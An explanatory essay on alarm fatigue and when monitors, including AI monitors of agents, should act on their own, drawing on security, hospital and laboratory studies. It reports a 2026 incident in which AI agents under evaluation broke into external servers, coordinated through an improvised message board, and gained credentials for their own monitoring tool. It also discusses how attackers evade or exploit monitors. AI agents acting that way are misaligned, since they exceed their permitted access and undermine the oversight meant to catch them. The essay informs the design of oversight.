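# Alarm fatigue and the reluctance to let AI monitors act

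## Alarms, false alarms and the power to act

Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms in people who have had many alarms that needed no response. It is best known on hospital wards, where bedside monitors sound day and night, but it also affects security analysts, pilots and plant operators. The alarms come from monitors, which are systems that watch a process and signal when something seems wrong. A monitor may be a sensor with a threshold, a program or an AI model. Some monitors, such as smoke detectors, can only signal. Many others could stop the danger themselves, by braking a car, deleting a file, shocking a heart or pausing an AI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer). But they often lack authority to act, meaning permission to intervene without waiting for a person.

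In computer security, it is ordinary practice to buy a monitor that can intervene and then forbid it to do so. An intrusion detection system watches a network for signs of attack and alerts staff. An intrusion prevention system does the same and can also cut the attacker's connection. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards agency NIST, note that administrators can usually switch off the prevention features, leaving only a detector. They advise organisations to begin that way on a live network, because a new installation is likely to produce many false alarms. Some products have a simulation mode, which records each intervention the system would have made without carrying it out. According to *Why do Intrusion Prevention's rules only log by default?*, a support page from the network equipment maker Arista, the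 company's product is "very good at generating false positives", and customers who block traffic in bulk may break their own internet connection.

Intrusion detection and intrusion prevention products recognise attacks equally well because, as O'Reilly's *A Warning Concerning Intrusion Prevention* points out, both use the same technology to separate authorised from unauthorised activity. Switching on prevention therefore changes the consequences of a mistake without improving accuracy.

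Keeping monitors from acting can also do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. The alert was correct. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is hard to know whether an automatic pause in June would have prevented the July break-in, and one bad outcome doesn't show how many other alerts the same staff were right to let pass.

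### The steps between warning and acting

Authority comes in degrees. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. By that definition a monitor that only warns has already automated something, namely the watching. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their functions run from gathering information, through analysing it and choosing a response, to carrying the response out. An organisation can automate the watching completely and leave the response to a person. Four steps of authority are enough to describe most monitors:

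| Step | What the monitor does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Signals that something is wrong | The danger runs its course |
| Recommend | Signals and proposes a response, which a person must approve | The danger runs its course |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces a response and carries it out after a delay | The response goes ahead |
| Act and report | Responds at once and informs a person afterwards | The response stands |

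The big change is from recommending a response to acting unless vetoed. If the analyst is asleep or busy with another alert, the response then goes ahead instead of waiting for approval. When the danger leaves only half a second for a veto, "act unless vetoed" is in practice "act and report".

People adapt to whichever arrangement they work under, and researchers have named the resulting habits. Compliance means acting when the monitor raises an alert, and reliance means not checking or acting while it is silent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. Approval fatigue arises at the "recommend" step, when a person who must approve or reject many requests, most of them harmless, becomes less attentive.

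Current AI products combine automated and human steps. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation when it identifies a potential problem. The monitor has authority to act, but it runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so a stop may come after the harmful step. OpenAI warns that the monitor can flag legitimate activity and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. For agents inside the company, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review that end in a human response.

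### Thresholds and rare dangers

Most monitors reduce what they observe to a number and raise an alert when it crosses a threshold. For example, a monitor might count failed connection attempts within a minute. If the threshold is five, a badly configured printer will trigger an alert. Raising the threshold to fifty prevents that alert, but the monitor will then miss an attacker who tries forty times. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no danger, and a miss is a real danger that raises no alert. The broader term "nonactionable alarm" covers any alert that calls for no response, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant.

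No setting eliminates both false alarms and misses. Scarfone and Mell observe that reducing one usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms to have fewer misses, which makes more work for the analysts who sort the alarms. This is sensible for a monitor that only warns, because a person can discard a false alarm but has no chance to correct a miss. The same setting may be a poor one for a monitor with authority to act, since nobody checks the alarm before the monitor intervenes. An organisation that has spent years tuning its monitor to give warnings has therefore probably tuned it wrongly for taking action.

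The rarity of danger makes matters worse. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all events that are dangerous, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of harmful events and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of harmless events trigger an alert. In one day:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
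- share of alerts that are true: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

That last figure is the positive predictive value. More than 99% of the alerts in this example are false, even with a 1% false-positive rate, because that rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, and there are a great many harmless events. People can easily mistake the false-positive rate for the share of alerts that are false.

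Ignoring the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, and in 2000 Axelsson worked out its consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the detector catches both and its false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alerts are true. Catching more intrusions raises that share only a little. At the 1-in-100,000 rate, 58% of alerts are true if the detector catches 70% of intrusions, and 66% are true if it catches them all.

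Axelsson also claimed that if only a small share of alerts were true, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate every one. On this view, the proportion of false alarms matters more than the workload. This was partly conjecture at the time, since Axelsson knew of no experiments on the question in intrusion detection and drew on research into power stations, paper mills and large ships.

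The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alert look very reliable. In the example, about 99,000 events a day raise no alert, and only one of them is harmful. Someone who assumes that an event is safe because it raised no alert will be right almost every time, and will have little chance to learn that the monitor misses a tenth of all harmful events.

### When acting is better than asking

Acting on every alert from such a monitor is expensive, and ignoring the alerts makes the monitor useless, a dilemma that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes as its starting point. Leaving each alert to a person looks like the way out. How good a way depends on four quantities:

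- p, the chance that an alert is true
- L, the harm that a correct intervention prevents
- C, the cost of a wrong intervention
- r, the share of true alerts that a human reviewer catches in time

If the monitor acts on every alert, each alert brings an expected gain of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. If it asks a person, and the person never stops a harmless event, the expected gain is prL. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, automatic action is better when pL − (1 − p)C is greater than prL, which rearranges to:

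(1 − p)C < p(1 − r)L

The left side is the expected cost of intervening wrongly, and the right side is the expected harm that gets past the reviewer. In the example there are about 111 false alerts for each true one, so automatic action is worthwhile only if L exceeds 111C ÷ (1 − r). If the reviewer catches 90% of true alerts, the harm must be more than about 1,111 times the cost of a wrong intervention, compared with about 139 times if the reviewer catches only 20%.

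Suppose a wrong intervention costs $100, for example because an employee cannot work for an hour, and each harmful event does $50,000 of damage. Automatic action prevents $450,000 of damage a day and causes about $100,000 of disruption, for a net gain of $350,000. The good reviewer saves $405,000 and the poor one $90,000. Asking the reviewer first is better if the reviewer catches more than about 78% of the true alerts.

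That standard is demanding, because at five minutes an alert, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review. Two people working eight-hour days would get through fewer than 200 a day. If they picked alerts at random, they would catch about a fifth of the true ones that day, even before they got tired. The number of alerts or actions that reviewers can examine properly in a given time is their review budget, and how best to divide it is a separate problem. The shortage of review time can be extreme with AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and used AI to read them.

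Horvitz described a related rule from office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. LookOut, a Microsoft Research program from the late 1990s, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of action and user intention, plotted the expected value of each option against the probability, and found that the lines cross at two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

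The alarm problem has the same structure once asking has a cost, k per alert. Asking then beats ignoring when p is above k ÷ (rL), and acting beats asking when p is above (C − k) ÷ (C + (1 − r)L). With the dollar figures above and k at $5, a reviewer who catches 90% should see every alert whose chance of being true is between about 0.01% and 1.9%. This range narrows from both ends as the reviewer catches less, and for one who catches 20% it is between 0.05% and 0.24%. The alerts in the example, at 0.9%, should therefore go to the first reviewer, but if only the second is available, acting without asking is better.

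Horvitz also remarked that designers can set such thresholds directly, without calculating them, but that this still implies a judgement about benefits and drawbacks. The same applies to an organisation that keeps its monitor at the "warn" step. If its reviewers catch a fifth of the true alerts, and its monitor performs like the one above, the organisation is behaving as though preventing one harm mattered less than avoiding 139 wrong interventions. That may be its actual judgement, or something other than L and C may be driving the decision.

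The assumption that reviewers never stop a harmless event favors the reviewers. A fuller comparison would count the errors of both the human and the automation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives an expected-value criterion for choosing between them, which includes the misses and false alarms of each, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. If the reviewer wrongly intervenes on a share f of the false alerts, the left side of the inequality becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)C, and the case for automatic action grows stronger. A reviewer with complete automation bias approves every intervention that the monitor recommends, so r and f are both 1. Asking that reviewer then gives the same results as automatic action, but later and with a person named as the approver.

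### How false alarms pull in both directions

False alarms affect both p and r, though the two look like separate quantities in the inequality. They lower p, which makes automatic action more likely to be a mistake. If alarm fatigue is real, they also wear out the reviewer and lower r, which makes asking less useful. People can therefore cite the same false alerts as a reason for or against giving a monitor authority to act.

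So a better monitor alone does not settle whether monitors should act automatically. The table shows how much harm, as a multiple of C, a correct intervention must prevent for automatic action to be the better choice. The monitor catches 90% of harmful events in both rows.

| False-positive rate | Share of alerts that are true | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1,111 | 139 |
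| 0.1% | 8.3% | 111 | 14 |

Suppose an organisation starts with the worse monitor and an exhausted reviewer, with a multiple of 139. Engineers then cut the false-positive rate by a factor of ten. If the reviewer stays exhausted, the multiple drops to 14 and the case for automatic action becomes much stronger. But daily alerts have also fallen from 1,009 to 109. If that restores the reviewer's attention to 90%, the multiple is 111. Everyone is better off than before, but the case for acting automatically rather than asking the reviewer is only slightly stronger. The result therefore depends heavily on how steeply r falls as false alarms increase, which can't be worked out from the algebra.

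One way to ease the conflict is to give the same monitor two thresholds, a strict one for acting and a looser one for asking a reviewer. Suppose the strict threshold catches 5 of the 10 harmful events and raises only 10 false alarms. A third of those alerts are true, and acting on them automatically is worthwhile once L exceeds 20C, even compared with sending them to the good reviewer. But the reviewer no longer sees the clearest alerts and is left with 4 true ones among roughly 990 false, a share of 0.4%. That queue is duller than before, so one would expect the reviewer's attention to fail.

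### Blame, reversibility and adversaries

The inequality adds up losses as though one party bore them all. Inside an organisation, they fall on different people. The manager who switched on automatic blocking has to explain a block that takes down a service, but if an analyst overlooks a true warning, the analyst has to explain it and the manager can show that the system worked. Leaving the decision to a person provides someone to blame, whether or not it improves safety. The manager may therefore count a wrong intervention as several times worse than it is. If the factor is ten, the multiple for the poor reviewer rises from 139 to about 1,389, and a monitor that ought to act will continue only to warn.

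Reversibility affects both L and C. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger real-time monitoring where an agent's actions have high stakes or are hard to undo, and lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as examples of irreversible actions. Reversibility also matters for the monitor's own actions. A person can resume a paused agent within minutes, so a wrong pause usually does little harm if somebody notices it, but a wrongly deleted file may be lost for good. The case for letting a monitor act is strongest when it can prevent irreversible harm with an action that can be undone. Even then, an average value of C can mislead, because false alarms can occur together. If the same harmless file is on ten thousand computers, a single error in the monitor can cause ten thousand wrong interventions at once.

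Adversaries also upset the calculation, because p and r are averages and an attacker can choose a moment that favors the attack. Scarfone and Mell describe attackers who disguise the form or timing of their activity, or who increase it so slowly that a monitor that learns from experience comes to treat it as normal. Axelsson repeats advice from the 1940s that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during working hours, when the staff are more used to false alarms and more likely to be lax. Against such an intruder, r is lower than the average a manager would measure over a year.

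Attackers can also exploit a monitor that acts automatically. They can learn what triggers it and provoke it into blocking legitimate users, or gain control of it and use whatever powers it holds. This is a practical concern with AI agents as well as human intruders. Sabin reported that during the events of July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

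## Bedside monitors and alarm fatigue in hospitals

The algebra doesn't show how much excess alarms slow down the people who have to respond, but hospital researchers have tried to measure it. Most of their work concerns the physiologic monitor, the bedside screen that tracks a patient's vital signs. Electrodes on the chest detect the heart's electrical activity, a clip on a finger estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying (the oxygen saturation), and either a cuff or a thin tube in an artery measures blood pressure.

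An alarm goes off when any of these measurements stays above or below its limit for a few seconds, as Drew, Harris and colleagues explain in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). The monitor also runs a program that looks for abnormal heart rhythms, and it raises technical alarms when, for instance, an electrode comes loose. Manufacturers supply default limits, and hospitals can change them. In the San Francisco intensive care units in that study, the default limits for heart rate were 50 and 130 beats a minute, and the lower limit for oxygen saturation was 90%. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit where the heart rate limits were 50 and 120 and the oxygen limit was 88%, with a 15-second delay before the oxygen alarm sounded. A patient with a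 steady saturation of 89% would set off the alarm in San Francisco but not in the other hospital.

Default limits suit a typical patient, and many people in intensive care are far from typical. Someone whose heart beats at 125 beats per minute for hours after an operation may trigger one alarm after another, even though the staff know about the fast rate and expect it. Movement can also trigger alarms. Drew and colleagues mention that brushing one's teeth can set off the alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, which then sounds until a clinician silences it. The monitor also evaluates most measurements separately. If the electrodes suggest that the heart has stopped but arterial pressure still rises and falls with each beat, a person can see that the alarm is false. Drew's reviewers used that comparison to identify false alarms. Many other alarms end before anyone could respond. In a Kenyan newborn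 unit, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 adult patients over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Emergency departments can be noisier because many patients share one space. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of one alarm every 30 seconds in urban and academic departments in Sweden, and one every two minutes in a rural one.

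### How many alarms matter

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, counted false alarms separately from true but unimportant ones in a study at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it reported the patient's state correctly. A valid alarm was also actionable if it led to treatment or to a bedside consultation with another clinician, or if it should have done so but the staff missed or misread it. Without that last condition, any alarm that everybody ignored would have counted as unimportant. They classified 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions, leaving out technical alarms:

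| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| False | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| True but unimportant | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

In total, 87.1% of the intensive care alarms and 99.0% of the ward alarms were nonactionable. More accurate sensors would have helped on the ward but much less in intensive care, where three-quarters of the alarms were true. Without the false alarms, 83% of intensive care alarms would still have needed no response. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart rate alarms were true, but none was actionable.

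The mix of alarms can be different for adults. Four nurse scientists working with Drew checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) reports that 3,861 of the study's alarms were for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Only 168 of these were true, and 93% of the true ones were too brief to warrant treatment. That leaves about 12 actionable alarms, or about 0.3% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms.

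Paine and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. The proportion of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. Some of this variation probably comes from the studies' methods, since a single person often decided which alarms were actionable. The reviewers did not try to separate false alarms from unimportant ones, because the studies measured validity so differently.

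### Slower responses after many alarms

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in 2012 and 2013 to find out whether so many alarms slow nurses down. They recorded 210 hours and 5,070 alarms, using up to six cameras in a room. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but not what was wrong. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

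The researchers then counted the nonactionable alarms that the same patient had produced in the previous 120 minutes. These are the average response times they estimated, from a statistical model of 647 alarms:

| Nonactionable alarms in previous 120 minutes | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

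In the raw figures for intensive care, the median response time rose from 1.6 minutes in the quietest group to 16.0 minutes in the noisiest. On the ward, the median was 9.8 minutes in the quietest group and 8.3 in the noisiest, but the slower responses took much longer. Nurses there responded to three-quarters of the alarms within 17.8 minutes in the quietest group and within 57.6 minutes in the noisiest. Long delays matter more than the median for a child in danger. In both settings, the difference between the two noisier groups could be due to chance.

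Paine and colleagues found only one other study that compared alarm load with response time. Nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference, although people in laboratory experiments respond more slowly when many alarms are false. The ward results fit poorly with Axelsson's conjecture that the proportion of false alarms matters more than the workload, but one small study is not enough to settle the question.

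Bonafide's group published a larger study in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video from a single unit. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives the average response time as seven minutes. It reports that nurses responded faster to patients with complex conditions and to children without family at the bedside. Nurses with less than a year's experience or only one patient were also faster. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* adds that nurses who had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention were quicker the next time. According to the trade publication McKnight's, response times grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth.

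News reports described the slowing over a shift as chronic alarm fatigue, but ordinary tiredness or work piling up during the day could equally explain it. The hospital's list of factors does not include recent nonactionable alarms, the main subject of the 2015 study. The larger study therefore supports the 2015 result less strongly than its headlines suggested.

Neither study can show that the alarms caused the delays, because nurses weren't randomly assigned to patients with many or few alarms. Patients who set off many alarms may be sicker or more restless, or their nurses may be busier. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) had too few nurses to adjust for such differences. They also looked first for patients with high alarm rates and filmed only on weekdays between 9 am and 6 pm. The nurses knew they were being filmed, though only four said it made them respond faster.

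Findings from one hospital may not hold in another. In a neonatal unit described in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a significant number of nurses reported responding faster when parents were in the room, the opposite of the Philadelphia result. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of alarm fatigue, which makes it hard to say which findings would count against it. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) set out to correct this in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*.

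### Ignoring alarms for good reasons

A nurse who responds slowly to a noisy monitor may be making a sensible choice. In a study published in 2019, researchers shadowed nine nurses on a children's ward for two hours at a time and asked them to think aloud. The monitors there produced about nine alarms per patient per hour. A nurse with three such patients would get 27 alarms an hour, and responding to each in person would take 54 minutes at two minutes a visit. If 1% of the alarms were actionable, as on the Philadelphia ward, the nurse would find something that needed action about once every four hours.

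The nurses entered the patient's room for 15 of the 45 alarms they noticed from outside. When they stayed out, they usually explained that the alarm had stopped quickly, that a parent or colleague was with the child, or that they had just checked the patient. The monitor cannot detect any of these relevant facts. Across 207 responses, the nurses treated the patient only 14 times, for example by clearing the airway or adjusting the oxygen supply.

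Asking nurses to think aloud can explain only how they respond to alarms they notice. In the sessions for which the researchers had complete data, the monitors recorded 483 alarms and the nurses responded to 175. Twice, a nurse said she could not hear her other patients' alarms from the room she was in.

The 2017 study gives better evidence that nurses choose well. Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, compared with seven minutes for alarms in general, and Bonafide took this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. However, HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. An average of under a minute across 50 alarms could easily include one or two dangerous delays.

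Johansson and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the least severe. They took one second longer to confirm a severe alarm for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and one second longer to confirm a minor alarm for every 4.8. This is consistent with busy staff letting less urgent alarms wait, though confirming an alarm is not the same as helping the patient.

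If nurses are choosing well which alarms to answer, then r, the share of true alerts that a reviewer catches in time, may be high even on a ward where the average response is slow. The average response time over all alarms is a poor measure of r when 99% of them need no response. Cutting the number of alarms on such a ward would save nurses time and interruptions but might not help them catch more emergencies. If fatigue explains the slow responses, the same cut would also improve r.

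Even a well-founded habit of discounting alarms can be dangerous, because a nurse who has learned that a patient's alarms rarely signal a real problem is likely to respond most slowly when that patient deteriorates.

### Deaths and new rules

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious US medical center died after a cardiac arrest. Several low heart rate alarms had sounded beforehand, but nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, the federal agency that investigated the death concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to it.

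In April 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued an alert citing more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database, and 80 in its own database of serious incidents (Joint Commission, 2013). Not all of these were cases of fatigue. ECRI (2013), a patient safety organisation, lists the main contributing factors in the Joint Commission's cases as missing or inadequate alarm systems, unsuitable settings, alarms that staff could not hear everywhere on the unit, and alarms wrongly switched off. Alarm fatigue may lead a nurse to switch off an alarm that never stops, but it does not make an alarm too quiet to hear.

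The totals are uncertain for other reasons too. ECRI notes that hospitals underreport such events, and it gives a much lower FDA figure of 216 manufacturer reports of deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Neither database counts the patients saved by alarms, so neither can show whether a hospital would be safer with fewer alarms.

The alert advised hospitals to list their devices with alarms, set guidelines for alarm limits and for adjusting them to individual patients, inspect the equipment and train staff. Alarm safety became one of the Joint Commission's national goals in 2014, and hospitals had until 2016 to adopt policies for managing alarms. The requirement remained after National Performance Goals replaced the earlier safety goals, a change the Joint Commission (2025) announced. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require a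 hospital to identify its most important alarms and state in writing who has authority to set, change or switch off their limits. These rules deal with people's authority over alarms and leave the monitor at the "warn" step.

### Trials of fewer alarms

Hospitals can cut alarms by widening the limits, adding a delay before the sound, replacing electrodes more often or adjusting the limits for each patient. These changes may also remove useful alarms. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which researchers lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% for patients in a recovery room after surgery. Alarms fell by 61%, but real episodes of low oxygen lasting more than a minute were more common (6% compared with 2%). Presumably nurses had been using the alarms at 90% to prevent some of these episodes. The researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed about as many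 alarms, but sudden, severe drops would have been detected later.

That trial was one of eight alarm-reduction studies in the review, and one of only five that measured patients' safety. Three of the other four that measured it reported no adverse effects. In one of them, staff on a children's ward cut alarms from 180 to 40 per patient per day without missing any acute deterioration. They made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell which ones worked.

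The remaining study did report better outcomes. A hospital began monitoring the oxygen saturation of every patient on a ward, with wide alarm limits and a delay before alarms sounded, and had only about four alarms per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. Because the hospital was adding monitors, the result is evidence that monitoring with few alarms can help patients, but it doesn't show what happens when a hospital removes alarms from monitors it already uses.

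Adjusting limits to each patient should be safer than widening them for everyone, but it takes time and skill. In 2015, nurses at the Philadelphia hospital needed a physician's order to change a limit. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to do common tasks on the type of monitor they used at work. Nearly all could change ordinary blood pressure limits, but only half could set the lower limit for mean pressure, and only 16 could turn off the alarms for irregular rhythms.

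Ruppel and colleagues tested software meant to make these adjustments easier. The monitor suggested a change if a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes or a measurement had been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time. The nurse could accept or dismiss the suggestion. Total alarms fell by only 2.8%. Heart rate alarms fell by 9.3%, while oxygen alarms barely changed. The nurses reported spending less time on nonactionable alarms. No alarm-related adverse events occurred before or after the software was introduced, so the study could not show an improvement in safety. Some of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software.

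Recent studies still mostly measure alarms and nurses. A US study included in the 2026 review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* adjusted heart rate and breathing rate limits by 15% and recorded 43% fewer nonactionable alarms, with no reported loss of safety. That study was not randomised, and the review's other evidence on individual limits and staff training comes from interviews and local improvement projects. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of intensive care nurses, 115 in all, to see whether a reminder improved their handling of alarms and reduced their fatigue. In a 2025 study of anaesthesia staff, *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, the researchers acknowledged that they still needed to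 measure patients' outcomes.

Mobilisation alarms, which are simpler than bedside monitors, warn staff that a patient at risk of falling is getting up. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports a randomised trial in which wards that used these alarms less did no worse than wards that used them as usual. The researchers could not tell whether removing the alarms completely was as safe, or whether the alarms prevented falls at all.

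The same doubt applies to monitors on ordinary wards. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a 2026 review, covers 12 studies that measured deaths after hospitals introduced continuous monitoring with alerts. Five found better survival and seven found no significant change. A trial in London is designed to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the monitoring. Under its protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, 200 patients wear the same sensors, but only a randomly chosen group's readings produce alerts. Most alarm research lacks this comparison, though with so few patients the trial is unlikely to detect a difference in deaths.

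### Why the monitor calls a nurse

Even when an alarm is true and important, clinicians usually still have to work out what to do. A child's oxygen saturation may fall because mucus is blocking the airway, because the oxygen supply is set too low or because a lung has collapsed. The alarm is the same in each case, but the treatment is different. Sometimes the right response is to consult another clinician rather than treat the patient, which is why Bonafide and colleagues counted consultation as action.

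The inequality in the previous section took it for granted that a monitor's response to a true alert would be the right one. For a patient that is a strong assumption. Let p be the chance that an alarm is actionable, and q the chance that the monitor would then give the right treatment. Let r be the chance that a nurse arrives in time and treats the patient correctly. L is again the harm that the right treatment prevents, and C the cost of a wrong one. Automatic treatment is then better only if:

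(1 − pq)C < p(q − r)L

If q is smaller than r, the right side is negative, and automatic treatment is worse no matter how much harm is at stake. Fewer false alarms would raise p but would not change that result. Even if a monitor could reliably distinguish a true fall in oxygen from a loose clip, that would not determine whether to clear the airway or turn up the oxygen.

For ventricular tachycardia there are fewer treatments to choose from, and the main obstacle to automatic treatment is that few alarms call for it (p is low). If Drew's monitors had treated every such alarm during the 31 days, they would have given about 320 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and could not have undone any of them. Automatic treatment is more practical when a device monitors for a single condition that it can recognise reliably and that has a standard remedy, which is the principle behind implanted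 defibrillators.

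## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable automation

Psychologists in a laboratory can give one group a reliable alarm and another group an unreliable one, and then attribute any difference in behaviour to the alarm. Hospital researchers could not randomly assign nurses to patients with many or few alarms. However, the dangers in laboratory experiments are simulated, and the participants are usually students.

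### Crying wolf and probability matching

Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) is the classic work on the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier warnings proved false. Breznitz began with a simple threat and made the experiments more complicated, varying the spacing of the warnings, the likelihood of the threat and the time people had to protect themselves. One chapter covers an obvious remedy, explaining why the earlier alarms were false. The effect also matters for public warnings. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms made people less likely to follow advice about severe weather.

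Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered around a quarter of them. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the same students, reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task made modest differences.

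Matching looks like a reasonable compromise, but it is usually a mistake for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Let p be the share of alarms that are true and s the share that the person answers. The person is right after answering a true alarm or ignoring a false one, so the share of correct decisions is:

sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

For a given p, this is a straight line in s, so its highest value is at one end, where the person answers either everything or nothing. Someone who matches sets s equal to p and ends up in between:

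| Share of alarms that are true | Correct if the person answers all | Correct if the person matches | Correct if the person answers none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

This count gives a miss the same weight as an unnecessary response. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, L is the harm prevented by answering a true alarm, and C is the harm done by answering a false one, then answering an alarm has an expected value of pL − (1 − p)C. Answering only a share of the alarms yields the same share of the total value. If a fire does ten times as much harm as a needless evacuation, answering every alarm is worthwhile even when only 25% are true. A person who matches their response rate to that 25% gets a quarter of the benefit and ignores three-quarters of the fires.

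A reviewer who cannot tell true alerts from false ones approves the same share of each, so r and f are equal in the earlier inequality comparing automatic action with asking a reviewer. The factors (1 − r) and (1 − f) cancel, leaving (1 − p)C < pL, the condition under which acting on an alert is better than ignoring it. Acting automatically is therefore better than asking this reviewer if the alerts are worth acting on, and ignoring them is better than asking if they aren't.

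People match in many settings besides alarms. Ellerby and Tunney's *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* describes a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward. It cites research suggesting that the tendency is instinctive but that people can override it.

### When people can check an alarm

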